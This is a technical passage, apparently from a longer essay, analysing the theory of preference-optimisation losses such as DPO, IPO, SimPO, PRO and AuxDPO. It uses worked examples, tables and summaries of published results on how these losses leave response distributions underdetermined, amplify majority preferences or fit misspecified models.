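| Logistic (DPO) | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.405, 1.386 | σ(m) | Yes |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 5)² | 1, 3 | ½ + 0.1m | Yes, with m between −5 and 5 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1, 1 | None | No, only the majority's choice |
| Logistic with target margin 1 (SimPO) | ln(1 + e^(1−m)) | 0.73, 2.15 | σ(m + 1)/[σ(m + 1) + σ(1 − m)] | Yes, but not through σ(m) |
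| Exponential | e^(−m) | 0.203, 0.693 | σ(2m) | Yes |
| Exponential capped at 3 | e^(−m), bent over below m = −0.405 | 0.203, infinite | σ(2m) | Only for η between about 0.31 and 0.69 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | 0.2, 0.6 | (1 + m)/2 | Yes, with m between −1 and 1 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^m)² | 0.405, 1.386 | σ(m) | Yes |
| Soft Kemeny | σ(−m) | infinite, infinite | None | No, only the majority's choice |
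| Hinge at zero (RRHF) | max(0, −m) | 0, 0 | None | No, not even the majority's choice |

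## Why the losses leave the full response distribution open

DPO, IPO and the other pairwise proper losses are lowest when the margin between two responses matches what raters prefer. But a margin is a difference, and many policies share the same one. Suppose a policy gives responses A and B the probabilities π(A) and π(B), and we multiply both by a factor c. DPO's margin becomes

m = β ln[c π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β ln[c π(B)/π_ref(B)].

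Multiplying both responses' probabilities by c adds ln c to each logarithm, and the two additions cancel, so the loss stays the same. The loss depends on the ratio of the two probabilities but not on their size. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. IPO and SLiC's ranking term have the same property. SimPO averages log-probabilities per token, so the factor has to depend on length. Multiplying each response's probability by cⁿ, where n is its length in tokens, leaves SimPO's margin unchanged.

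### Four responses and one comparison

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with reference probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Raters have compared only A and B, and they prefer A with probability η = 0.8. With β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of ln 4. The reference model gives A and B equal probabilities, so every policy that makes A four times as likely as B has this margin.

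| Policy over A, B, C, D | DPO loss | Log loss on text that is 80% A and 20% B | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64, 0.16, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.724 | 0.154 |
| 0.32, 0.08, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.500 | 1.417 | 0.459 |
| 0.04, 0.01, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.500 | 3.496 | 1.814 |

All three policies minimise DPO's expected loss. The first raises A's probability from 0.4 to 0.64, the second lowers it to 0.32, and the third lowers it to 0.04 and gives 0.9 to D, a response no rater has seen. So the loss can reach its minimum while the preferred response becomes less likely.

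*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. If a policy minimises DPO's loss, then multiplying the probabilities of all the labelled responses to a prompt by a common factor, and spreading the remaining probability over the other responses in any way, gives another minimiser. RLHF and DPO share one solution, the policy π\* from DPO's derivation, but DPO has many others.

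We can also describe the ambiguity in terms of rewards. Let A have a reward of ln 4 and B a reward of 0, as the comparisons imply. The first policy in the table is then the exact solution of RLHF's penalised objective if C and D both have a reward of 0.92, the second if both have 2.71, and the third if C has 3.00 and D has 5.89. The three policies correspond to different rewards for C and D, and the data contain no information about either. For a related reason, Wills and colleagues warn that accuracy in predicting preferences does not establish that a model's own responses have improved.

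### Why log loss on text has no such freedom

The table also gives each policy's log loss on text in which A makes up 80% and B 20%. Multiplying both probabilities by c changes this loss by −ln c. The second policy halves the first policy's probabilities for A and B, which adds 0.693 to the loss, and dividing them by 16 adds 2.773. Because the log loss depends on the probabilities themselves, moving probability from A and B to C and D always raises it, and the loss is lowest when C and D have no probability. SLiC's additional next-token term distinguishes in this way between policies that the preference loss scores equally.

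A scoring rule can elicit a whole distribution without absolute probabilities. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) describes proper rules that need the forecast only up to a scale factor, and *Proper local scoring rules* does the same for continuous quantities. We can remove the scale factor by making the probabilities sum to one. The rules for discrete outcomes rely on a graph that links each outcome to its neighbours. In the DPO example, no comparison links A and B to C and D, so the probabilities of A and B can shrink together while those of C and D grow.

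### When comparisons fix the distribution

The comparisons form a graph with a point for each response and a line between any two that raters have compared. The example has one line, from A to B. If raters also compare A with C and A with D, and prefer A with probability 0.8 each time, the three comparisons fix three probability ratios. Because the probabilities must sum to one, these ratios determine all four. DPO then has one minimiser, (0.727, 0.182, 0.045, 0.045).

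In general, a preference loss determines the full response distribution if the compared pairs connect every response to every other, directly or through intermediate responses, the policy can take any distribution, and every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Connecting n possible responses to a prompt requires at least n − 1 compared pairs.

A finite set of labels must meet a stricter condition, which Ford proved in 1957 for the Bradley-Terry model. We draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. A unique, finite estimate exists if and only if we can get from any response to any other by following the arrows. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the result for strengths that sum to one. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, these strengths are the policy's probabilities. A single record in which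 A beat B fails this condition because an arrow leads from A to B but none leads back.

Comparisons that connect all the responses may therefore still be too few for an estimate to exist, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. Even when an estimate exists, it may be poor. According to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026), its error depends roughly on how efficiently information spreads through the graph of comparisons.

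Preference datasets fall far short of this condition. Guo and colleagues note that a prompt commonly comes with only one pair of responses, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. Cheaper labels would not solve the problem either. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider training a policy to match the reward gaps given by a known reward function, which can label any number of pairs. They prove that this recovers RLHF's optimal policy if the training distribution covers every pair of possible responses.

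### How little the chosen responses can keep

Fisch and colleagues also analyse DPO's minimisers when no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Each pair has a single label, so η estimated from the data is 1 and the best margin is infinite. They prove that a policy approaches the minimum of the loss exactly when, in every pair, the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the chosen response's probability goes to zero. In the limit, the rejected responses have zero probability and the chosen ones need only have a probability above zero, so nearly all the probability can go to responses that don't appear in the data.

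With the same four responses, β = 0.1 and one record in which A beat B, making B extremely unlikely lowers the loss far more than keeping A likely. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.0001 has a loss of 0.338. A policy that gives A only 0.001 and leaves almost 99.9% to C and D has a loss of 0.00005, because it makes B less likely than A by a factor of e^100.

Fisch and colleagues explain that a larger β can slow the optimiser's approach to these solutions but cannot remove them. They consider their assumptions more realistic than they look, since most pairs have only one or a few labels and policies have billions of parameters. One assumption still does not match practice, though. Language models do not store a separate parameter for each response, so an update that makes one text less likely also affects others that share its words.

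Fisch and colleagues' result relies on infinite margins. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can fail even when the true rewards are bounded and the policy has learned them almost exactly. Its counterexample has three responses, the third of which has zero probability under the reference model. If the reward implied by the policy (β times the log-ratio, plus a constant) is too low by the same small amount δ for the first two responses, the ratio of their probabilities is still correct, so DPO's loss is at its minimum. But each has only e^(−δ/β) times the probability it should have, and the third response gets the rest. With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the third response gets 63% of all the probability.

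The reference model gives the third response no probability, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite and the policy's value under RLHF's objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO and conjecture that other methods that train on a fixed set of pairs fail in the same way.

They also prove that global coverage prevents the failure. This condition requires a constant K such that no policy can give any response more than K times its reference probability. DPO's shortfall from the best possible objective is then at most of order K√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implied rewards. A language model gives every text some positive probability, so K and the KL divergence are finite. But the condition requires every text to have a reference probability of at least 1/K. With 10^470 possible texts, K must be at least 10^470, which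 makes the bound useless in practice.

### A penalty on the policy's own samples

The KL divergence in RLHF's penalty is the average of ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over responses drawn from the policy. For the third policy in the table, nine in ten of these responses would be D, each with a log ratio of ln 9, or 2.20. The penalty would therefore be large even though no rater had compared D with anything. DPO's loss uses only the probabilities of labelled responses, so it doesn't include D's probability.

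Song and colleagues use this difference to prove a bound. If the learned rewards all lie between −R and R, the best policy for RLHF's objective has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference model. The reference model has no penalty and an average reward of at least −R. The best policy must score at least as high on the objective, and its average reward is at most R, so its penalty, which is β times the KL divergence, cannot exceed 2R.

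This guarantee can be weak. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, the bound is 100, and Song and colleagues note that a policy within such a bound can still make some responses exponentially more likely than the reference model does. The penalty also does not supply the missing information about C and D. If the reward model overrates D, RLHF will also favour D, though less than it would without the penalty.

Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, adds this penalty to DPO's loss. It needs fresh samples from the policy but no labels for them. In the four-response example, even a tiny weight on the penalty would select the one of DPO's tied minimisers that is closest to the reference model, (0.614, 0.153, 0.116, 0.116), with a KL divergence of 0.151.

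They tested HyPO by training two models to summarise Reddit posts, with three random seeds each. At 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO had a lower KL divergence than DPO (27.1 against 44.9) and a higher win rate as judged by GPT-4 (46.4% against 42.2%). At 2.8 billion, the divergence was 49.0 for HyPO and 69.0 for DPO, and the win rates were 50.5% and 44.4%. DPO drifted further in both cases, as the theory allows. But HyPO's win rates were below those of full reinforcement learning in earlier work, so drift may not be DPO's only disadvantage.

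### The label-free part of DPO's loss

Guo and colleagues found a penalty inside DPO's loss as well. It follows from an identity for the sigmoid function, ln σ(m) − ln σ(−m) = m, which lets us rewrite the expected loss on a pair:

−η ln σ(m) − (1 − η) ln σ(−m) = −(η − ½)m − ½[ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)].

Only the first term on the right depends on the preferences, through η, and it rewards a margin in the majority's direction. The second term is lowest at m = 0, where the policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the two responses. Up to a constant, it is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(m). At η = 0.8 and m = 1.386, the two terms are −0.416 and 0.916, which add up to the same 0.500 as before.

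Now average over all pairs of responses drawn from a distribution μ. Guo and colleagues show that DPO's loss has the same gradient as

−β E_y[s(y) ln π(y)] + ½ E_{y₁,y₂}[KL(fair coin ‖ coin with probability σ(m))],

where m is the margin of y₁ over y₂. The score s(y) is the average probability that raters prefer y to another response from μ, minus one half. The second term, the regulariser, needs no labels. If μ gives every possible response a positive probability, the regulariser is zero only when the policy equals the reference model. Shrinking A and B together would then change their margins over C and D, and the regulariser would register it.

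Standard DPO estimates both terms on labelled pairs. In the example, the loss then depends only on the margin between A and B, which does not change when both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. Guo and colleagues conclude that DPO oversimplifies the regulariser and that restoring the full term resolves the underdetermination.

Their explanation of the cause needs a small correction. They suggest that the preference term alone would control absolute probabilities, because it contains each response's log-probability separately, and that the shortened regulariser removes this control. But the scores average zero over the labelled responses, so multiplying all their probabilities by a constant c leaves the preference term unchanged too. Neither term fixes the absolute probabilities on labelled pairs, and only the missing comparisons with unlabelled responses can fix them.

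Those comparisons need no raters, because the regulariser uses no labels. Suppose μ covers every response and the loss with the full regulariser has a minimum. Guo and colleagues prove that, at this minimum, all unlabelled responses have the same ratio k of trained probability to reference probability. Labelled responses with positive scores have ratios above k, and those with negative scores have ratios below it. This rules out displacement at the minimum when a prompt has a single labelled pair. The ratios must average one under the reference model, and the chosen response has the highest ratio, so it must be more likely than it was at the start. With several labelled pairs, some chosen responses could still lose probability.

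### PRO and its results

Computing the full regulariser would mean going through every possible text. Guo and colleagues' method, Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), instead merges all the unlabelled responses into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. In the version for pairs, the loss treats the hyper response as tied with both A and B. In the four-response example, this loss is lowest when A has probability 0.567 (up from 0.4), B has 0.246, and C and D together have 0.187 (down from 0.2). The loss still doesn't determine the split between C and D, because it contains only their sum.

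The artificial ties also weaken the policy's preference. The margin between A and B is now 0.834, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.80. For a single pair, we can still recover η, but through a different inverse link, η = σ(m) + σ(m/2) − ½. The weaker preference helps at η = 1, where DPO's best margin is infinite and PRO's is only about 1.5.

Guo and colleagues simplified the method further for their experiments. The labelled responses are a negligible fraction of all possible texts, so the hyper response has a probability very close to one under both the policy and the reference model. Its log-ratio is therefore almost zero, and they set it to exactly zero. This leaves DPO's loss plus a term that pulls the probability of each labelled response towards its reference value. The experiments therefore test whether anchoring the labelled responses helps, but they do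 not test a direct constraint on how probability moves among the unlabelled ones.

The anchor worked as intended on the labelled responses. Guo and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses. DPO first raised the probabilities of chosen responses relative to the reference model, then steadily lowered them. Under PRO, the probabilities of chosen responses stayed above their reference values throughout training.

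The effect on quality varied by benchmark. With the best β for each method, the pairwise version of PRO scored 29.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and DPO 19.2. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges answers, PRO won 20.2% of comparisons after a correction for length and DPO won 18.4%. Without the correction, DPO was slightly ahead, 19.8% to 19.6%. DPO also did slightly better on ARC, a set of science questions, 61.8 to 61.3.

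On a second dataset, DPO made a Pythia model's answers much longer as training went on, and its win rate fell. Under PRO, both length and win rate stayed near their first measured values. Guo and colleagues treat the growth in length as a symptom of underdetermination. However, answers also grew under KTO, from about 114 to 236 on the paper's length measure, and KTO does not use a margin between two responses, so longer answers can evidently have other causes.

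The strength of the regulariser mattered most when good responses were scarce. Guo and colleagues tested a version of PRO that uses responses individually labelled good or bad, and discarded 99% of the good ones. At the default strength, the win rate was 5.6% and the model produced repeated, meaningless tokens. Making the regulariser seven times stronger raised the win rate to 57.2%. This fits their proof that PRO's loss is guaranteed to have a minimum only if the regulariser is strong enough to outweigh the preference term.

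### Whether training reaches these policies

The proofs by Fisch, Song and their colleagues show that DPO's loss has minimisers with almost all their probability on unseen responses, but not that training finds them. An optimiser starts at the reference model and follows one path, which depends on the model's parameters as well as on the loss. For instance, if the four-response policy has one adjustable score per response, gradient descent ends at (0.667, 0.167, 0.083, 0.083), where A has gained probability and C and D have lost some.

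Other models behave differently. Fisch and colleagues analyse a policy that treats a text as an unordered bag of words, and prove that training lowers an upper bound on the chosen response's probability. Song and colleagues trained a policy over 500 responses with no shared features, using comparisons among only half of them, and the average probability of the other half rose. If each response had its own score and all responses started equally likely, gradient descent would lower that average, so the rise must come from some other detail of the set-up.

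Probability can also move to unseen responses for good reason. Song and colleagues give an example with three equally likely responses whose scores depend on two shared features. The second response lies halfway between the other two, so the policy must make the score gap between the second and third equal to the gap between the first and second. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and raters compare only the first two responses. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the unseen response the worst.) With β = 1, DPO learns the gap of 4.5 from the labelled pair and extends it to the third response, whose probability rises from a third to 0.99. Both labelled responses become less likely, including the one raters preferred, but the resulting policy is correct for the true rewards.

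Song and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 shared features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Under both DPO and reinforcement learning, the preferred responses lost probability on average and the unseen best response gained it. When no comparisons cover the unseen responses, how well the model generalises from the labelled ones determines whether the probability goes to good responses.

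## Why a correct fit to preferences can still give an overconfident or wrong policy

Suppose raters have compared enough pairs to connect every possible response to a prompt, and training has matched every preference probability η exactly. DPO's loss then has a single minimiser, which determines the probability of every response. But the resulting policy can still be far more one-sided than the raters were. With few labels per pair or a limited model, it can even favour the wrong response.

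### How a small β amplifies a preference

At the minimum of DPO's loss, the margin of A over B equals the log-odds of η. The margin is β times the log-ratio gap, so we can divide by β and take exponentials to find the policy's odds:

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × [η/(1 − η)]^(1/β).

The policy's odds of A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by a second factor, which is the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. When β = 0.1, that power is 10. If the reference model makes A and B equally likely and η = 0.8, the preference odds are 4 and the policy's odds are 4^10, or about a million to one, although a fifth of raters prefer B. The table shows A's share of the pair's combined probability in this and other cases.

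| Raters who prefer A | A's share, β = 1 | A's share, β = 0.1 | A's share, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.98 | above 0.999999 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.999999 | above 0.999999 |

RLHF's penalised objective has the same solution, so it produces the same amplification. DPO's forecast of the raters' choice is still correct, because the best margin is the same for every β. The error comes only from reading the policy's own odds as a forecast, which would suggest that almost no rater prefers B.

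Without its KL penalty, RLHF's objective has the same fault as the linear score for rain forecasts. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that if 51% of raters prefer A, the best policy never gives B. As the penalty's weight β shrinks, the best policy with the penalty also approaches never giving B.

Policy odds of a million to one can be appropriate, because preference odds measure how often raters choose A over B, not how likely A is to be correct. If A gives the right date for a battle and B the wrong one, η = 0.8 may only mean that a fifth of raters didn't notice the error, and a good model should almost never answer B. If A and B are equally sensible suggestions for dinner, the same policy odds remove variety that many users would want. If raters chose A for its confident tone but B was right, amplifying their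 preference makes the policy almost always wrong. The loss has the same value in all three cases, so we have to measure whether preference training makes models overconfident about facts rather than infer it from this formula.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues want the policy to achieve what they call preference matching, which means that if 80% of raters prefer A to B, the policy gives A four times as often as B. By the formula above, RLHF achieves this for every pair only if β = 1 and the reference model makes all responses equally likely. Two studies they cite found disagreement rates of 23% and 37% even among trained raters, so a policy that ignores minority preferences would ignore many people.

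Their main concern is the reference model rather than β. Suppose β = 1 and η = 0.8, but the reference model makes B 99 times as likely as A. The policy's odds for A are then 4/99, so it gives B 96% of the pair's probability although most raters prefer A. As the reference odds become more extreme, the raters' preferences affect the policy less, and Xiao and colleagues call the limit "preference collapse". DPO's loss does not penalise this, because its margin compares the policy with the reference model. Wills and colleagues make the same point about preference accuracy, which measures whether the preferred response gained on the other relative to the reference model, not whether it is now more likely.

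Such lopsided reference odds seem to be common. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability. The reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the lopsided odds are partly due to differences in length, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Twenty extra tokens with a probability of one half each make a response about a million times less likely.

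A smaller β reduces the reference model's influence but amplifies the majority's preference. In the example with reference odds of 99 to 1 against A, lowering β to 0.1 gives odds of about 10,600 to 1 in favour of A. No single β removes both distortions for every pair. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences from the same family does not help either, because the reference model stays in the formula.

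They therefore replace the KL penalty with an entropy term and maximise the average of r(x, y) − ln π(y|x). The algebra from the first step of DPO's derivation shows that the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp r(x, y), which is preference matching. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity, a measure of how unnatural its text is, of about 2,340, compared with about 7 with the KL penalty. This is probably because meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones, so even a small probability for each adds up to a large total.

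A second version applies the entropy term only to responses that have a reasonably high probability under the reference model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. It reduced the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. Because the comparison is with a reward model, not with people, it shows that the method works as derived but not that users get a fairer mix of answers.

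### One label per pair

So far η has been the true preference probability, but training relies on an estimate from the labels. With one label per pair, as in the proof by Fisch and colleagues, the estimated η is 1 and DPO's best margin is infinite for any β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can easily happen when the true η is only 0.8. One time in five the rater picks B, and the best policy then never gives the response that most raters prefer. A few more labels per pair only partly solve the problem, because with η = 0.8 five raters still all agree about a third of the time.

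Properness does not prevent this, because it concerns the expected loss under the true probabilities. Under any strictly proper rule, a weather forecaster who could choose each day's forecast after seeing the weather would choose 0 or 1 every time. Scores on real forecasts are informative because the forecaster has to use one method for many days. Preference training likewise needs the model to give similar pairs similar margins. If 100 similar pairs must share one margin and 80 of the labels favour the same kind of response, the best margin is ln 4 again.

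Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds function. They describe a family of objectives that maximise the average of Ψ(η) minus a KL penalty, where Ψ is any increasing function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO correspond to taking the log-odds as Ψ. The log-odds function has no upper limit, and it increases more when η rises from 0.99 to 0.999 (by 2.31) than when η rises from 0.5 to 0.9 (by 2.20). IPO uses η itself, which cannot exceed 1, so its optimal log-ratio gap stays finite even with a single label, and a larger τ reduces that gap.

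RLHF can be less affected by single labels than DPO, although its reward model has the same infinite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted, with finite rewards, so β has an effect again. A reward gap of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4 when β = 1 and by nearly 500 million when β = 0.1. Underfitting therefore lets the developer control amplification through β but doesn't remove it. Stopping DPO early has a similar effect, though the strength of the regularisation then depends on the training schedule.

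Extra labels cannot help when η really is 1. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) considers pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, where the preference is certain. Pushing the probability of incorrect solutions too hard towards zero can damage the model's general performance, because correct and incorrect solutions often share many tokens.

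### When the model cannot fit every pair

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can take any distribution over responses. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so it may be unable to express the true rewards. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what DPO finds in that case. Among the rewards r that the model can express, it picks those that minimise

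Σ n_ij KL(p_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j)),

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between responses i and j, and p_ij is the true probability that raters prefer i to j. If the model can express the true rewards, every KL term can be zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise DPO fits the pairs with many comparisons at the expense of the others.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The responses start out equally likely. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely. The table gives the results for β = 1.

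| Training | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers for all three pairs | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and B | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 2.20 |
| RLHF's objective with the true rewards | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

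When nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets the margin between them to its correct value of 1. This requires a positive θ, which makes B, the best response, the least likely of the three and lowers the average reward below its starting value. If the remaining comparisons are split evenly between the other two pairs, this reversal begins once comparisons between A and C make up about 65% of the total.

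This failure is worse than likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response may lose probability but still becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Here raters prefer B to A, yet A becomes more likely and B less likely. The example assumes unlimited data and exact minimisation of the loss, so the result is not due to noise or poor optimisation. Each of the three responses starts with a probability of a third, which satisfies the global coverage condition of Song and colleagues. Their guarantee still holds, because it limits DPO's shortfall only when the implied rewards are nearly correct, which is impossible with this policy.

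RLHF does better in the last row because Gopalan and colleagues assume that its reward model has learned the true rewards. A reward model with the same single parameter would be wrong in the same way as DPO, and so would the policy trained on it. The argument for a separate reward model is therefore that it can be more flexible than the change in the policy.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset δ to the implied reward of each labelled response. To a first approximation, the offsets must not change the policy that RLHF would choose. In the example, this allows any offsets that are equal for A and B. Offsets of 1.5 for A and B and 0 for C, together with θ = −0.5/β, match all three preference probabilities exactly, so the result no longer depends on how many times each pair was compared. The resulting θ agrees with RLHF's when β is large, but only roughly at β =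 1, where AuxDPO gives −0.5 and RLHF gives about −1.

AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO in the paper's experiments. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When it was trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. However, for a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, IPO improved preference accuracy on MMLU-Pro slightly more than AuxDPO did.

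It is less clear that AuxDPO's gains come from the mechanism in the proof. The exact constraint requires the reference model's gradients for the labelled responses, weighted by the offsets, to add up to zero. A large model has many more parameters than there are labelled responses, so these gradients are usually linearly independent. Only offsets of zero then satisfy the constraint, which would make AuxDPO the same as DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues therefore use a looser method than the one they analyse, in which they only penalise violations within each batch and keep the offsets from shrinking to zero. However, AuxDPO also did markedly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter. This supports their explanation, because a lack of flexibility should do the most harm in those cases.

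### What a low loss guarantees

When a model cannot match every η, a small excess loss does not always guarantee that it ranks most pairs correctly. The bound of Wills and colleagues seems to guarantee this, since an excess loss of 0.005 lowers accuracy by at most ten percentage points. However, *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves that for certain sets of models, no bound of this kind can guarantee anything.

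The proof uses two nearly synonymous responses. Suppose every rater prefers B to A, but no model in the set can separate their scores by more than 0.01. With β = 1, a model that scores all responses equally has a logistic loss of 0.693, only 0.005 above the best model's 0.688. But the best model ranks the pair correctly, while the equal-scoring model produces a tie, which counts as an error under the paper's convention. If the largest possible gap between the scores were smaller, the difference in loss would shrink, but the equal-scoring model's ranking error would stay at 100%.

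Both results hold because they measure excess loss from different baselines. Mohri and Zhong compare a model with the best one in its own set. Wills and colleagues compare it with the best of all possible functions, which could give B an unlimited margin and bring the loss to zero. By their measure, the model with the tie has an excess of 0.693, and their bound allows accuracy to fall by up to 118 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. A loss close to the best that a particular model can achieve therefore doesn't ensure accurate rankings, although a loss close to the best possible one does.

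Under the logistic loss, every wrongly ranked label has a loss of at least ln 2, so with an average loss of 0.01, at most 1.4% of labels can be ranked wrongly. Mohri and Zhong therefore overstate their result when they write that minimising the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. The error can stay high when only the excess loss over the best model in the set falls to zero.

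Mohri and Zhong's assumptions also probably don't describe language models in general. If a set of models can rank a pair correctly and scale its scores up without limit, it can separate that pair by any amount, so the proof's inseparable pair does not exist. They also prove that when scores can grow without limit, DPO's loss leads to correct rankings on a finite set of consistent, separable labels. The negative result fits better where training keeps the model close to its starting point, for example with small adapters.

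They propose a target margin. Requiring every model to separate every pair by at least γ would give a useful bound. However, a continuous model could then never change which of two responses it prefers as the prompt changes, because the margin would have to pass through zero. They therefore put γ into the loss instead, as SimPO does. The new bound adds a term for pairs that the model cannot separate by γ. For the near-synonyms above, with γ = 1, this term is 0.994, so the bound again allows an error of 100%. Their proof of the new bound also works with γ = 0, so it does not show that a target margin is necessary.

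Their method, SA-DPO, makes the target margin proportional to how different the two responses are:

−ln σ(m − τΔ(y_w, y_l)),

where Δ can be, for instance, the distance between numerical representations of their meanings, and τ scales it. A fixed target would demand a clear separation even between synonyms. For each pair, SA-DPO's loss passes the properness test in the same way as SimPO's, but the link now depends on the pair, so we need to know Δ to recover η from a margin.

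On Qwen2.5-7B, 72.3% of test pairs reached Mohri and Zhong's target margin after SA-DPO, compared with 63.0% after SimPO and 58.0% after DPO. SA-DPO trains for this margin, so the result is weak evidence that its answers are better. Its generated answers also won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons, which is more relevant but does not show that the consistency theory explains the gain.

### When no set of rewards fits the raters

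A more flexible model cannot help if the raters' preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.8. These preferences contain no cycle, and the order is clearly A, B, C. But under Bradley-Terry, a probability of 0.8 means a reward difference of 1.386. If A's reward exceeds B's by that amount and B's exceeds C's by the same amount, A's must exceed C's by 2.773, which implies a preference probability of 0.94. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit forecasts 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.87 for A over C, when the correct value for each is 0.8.

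Wills and colleagues measure this misfit by adding up the preference log-odds around a triangle of responses, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when some set of rewards fits all the preferences. In the example, it is 1.386. They square the sum, average it over random triangles, and prove that the best achievable loss exceeds the ideal loss by at most 1/24 of this average plus a term for the limits of the network. A bigger network shrinks only the second term. They also prove that if preferences and forecasts stay away from 0 and 1, a positive average leaves some excess loss that no network can remove.

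DPO can misfit preferences even when every response has a true reward, if the probability of a choice is not the sigmoid of the difference in reward. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the probability is instead the standard normal CDF of the difference. Raters then prefer A to B, and B to C, with probability 0.841, and A to C with probability 0.977. These probabilities have log-odds of 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76. DPO's log-odds for the first two pairs must add up to its log-odds for the third, but the raters' first two add up to only 3.34, so DPO can only fit a compromise.

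Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, does not assume a known link, only that the preference probability rises with the difference in reward. If the model can express the best policy under a KL limit, the preference probability is an unknown increasing function of that policy's log-ratio gap. One of his methods fits this function and the policy together, another estimates the function by regressing the labels on the gap, and a third uses only the order of the gaps. He proves that, under further conditions, including enough variety in the comparisons, the methods converge to the best policy.

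The unknown function absorbs β, so the comparisons alone do not determine how sharp the policy should be. Kallus instead has the developer limit the KL divergence from the reference model. This makes explicit a choice that is implicit in DPO's β, but it does not solve Gopalan and colleagues' problem, because his results assume a model flexible enough to express the best policy. He describes his experiments, on synthetic data and a Qwen3 model, as a proof of concept.

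The Bradley-Terry model can also fail when raters choose among more than two responses. Its usual extension gives each response a probability of being chosen proportional to exp r(x, y), so the odds between two responses do not depend on the other options, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with guesses at a person's favourite pet. If half the population prefers dogs, adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" should not change dog's share, but the model lowers it from a half to a third when all three responses have equal rewards.

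In a second example, 60% of people like one kind of message and 40% like another. People offered two messages of the first kind and one of the second choose them with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The log loss is a proper scoring rule for these three outcomes, and a reward model can match their probabilities exactly. But the minority's message then has the highest reward, by ln(4/3), and with equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the policy would give it about 90% of the probability. If people had compared the messages in pairs, the majority's messages would have had the higher reward.

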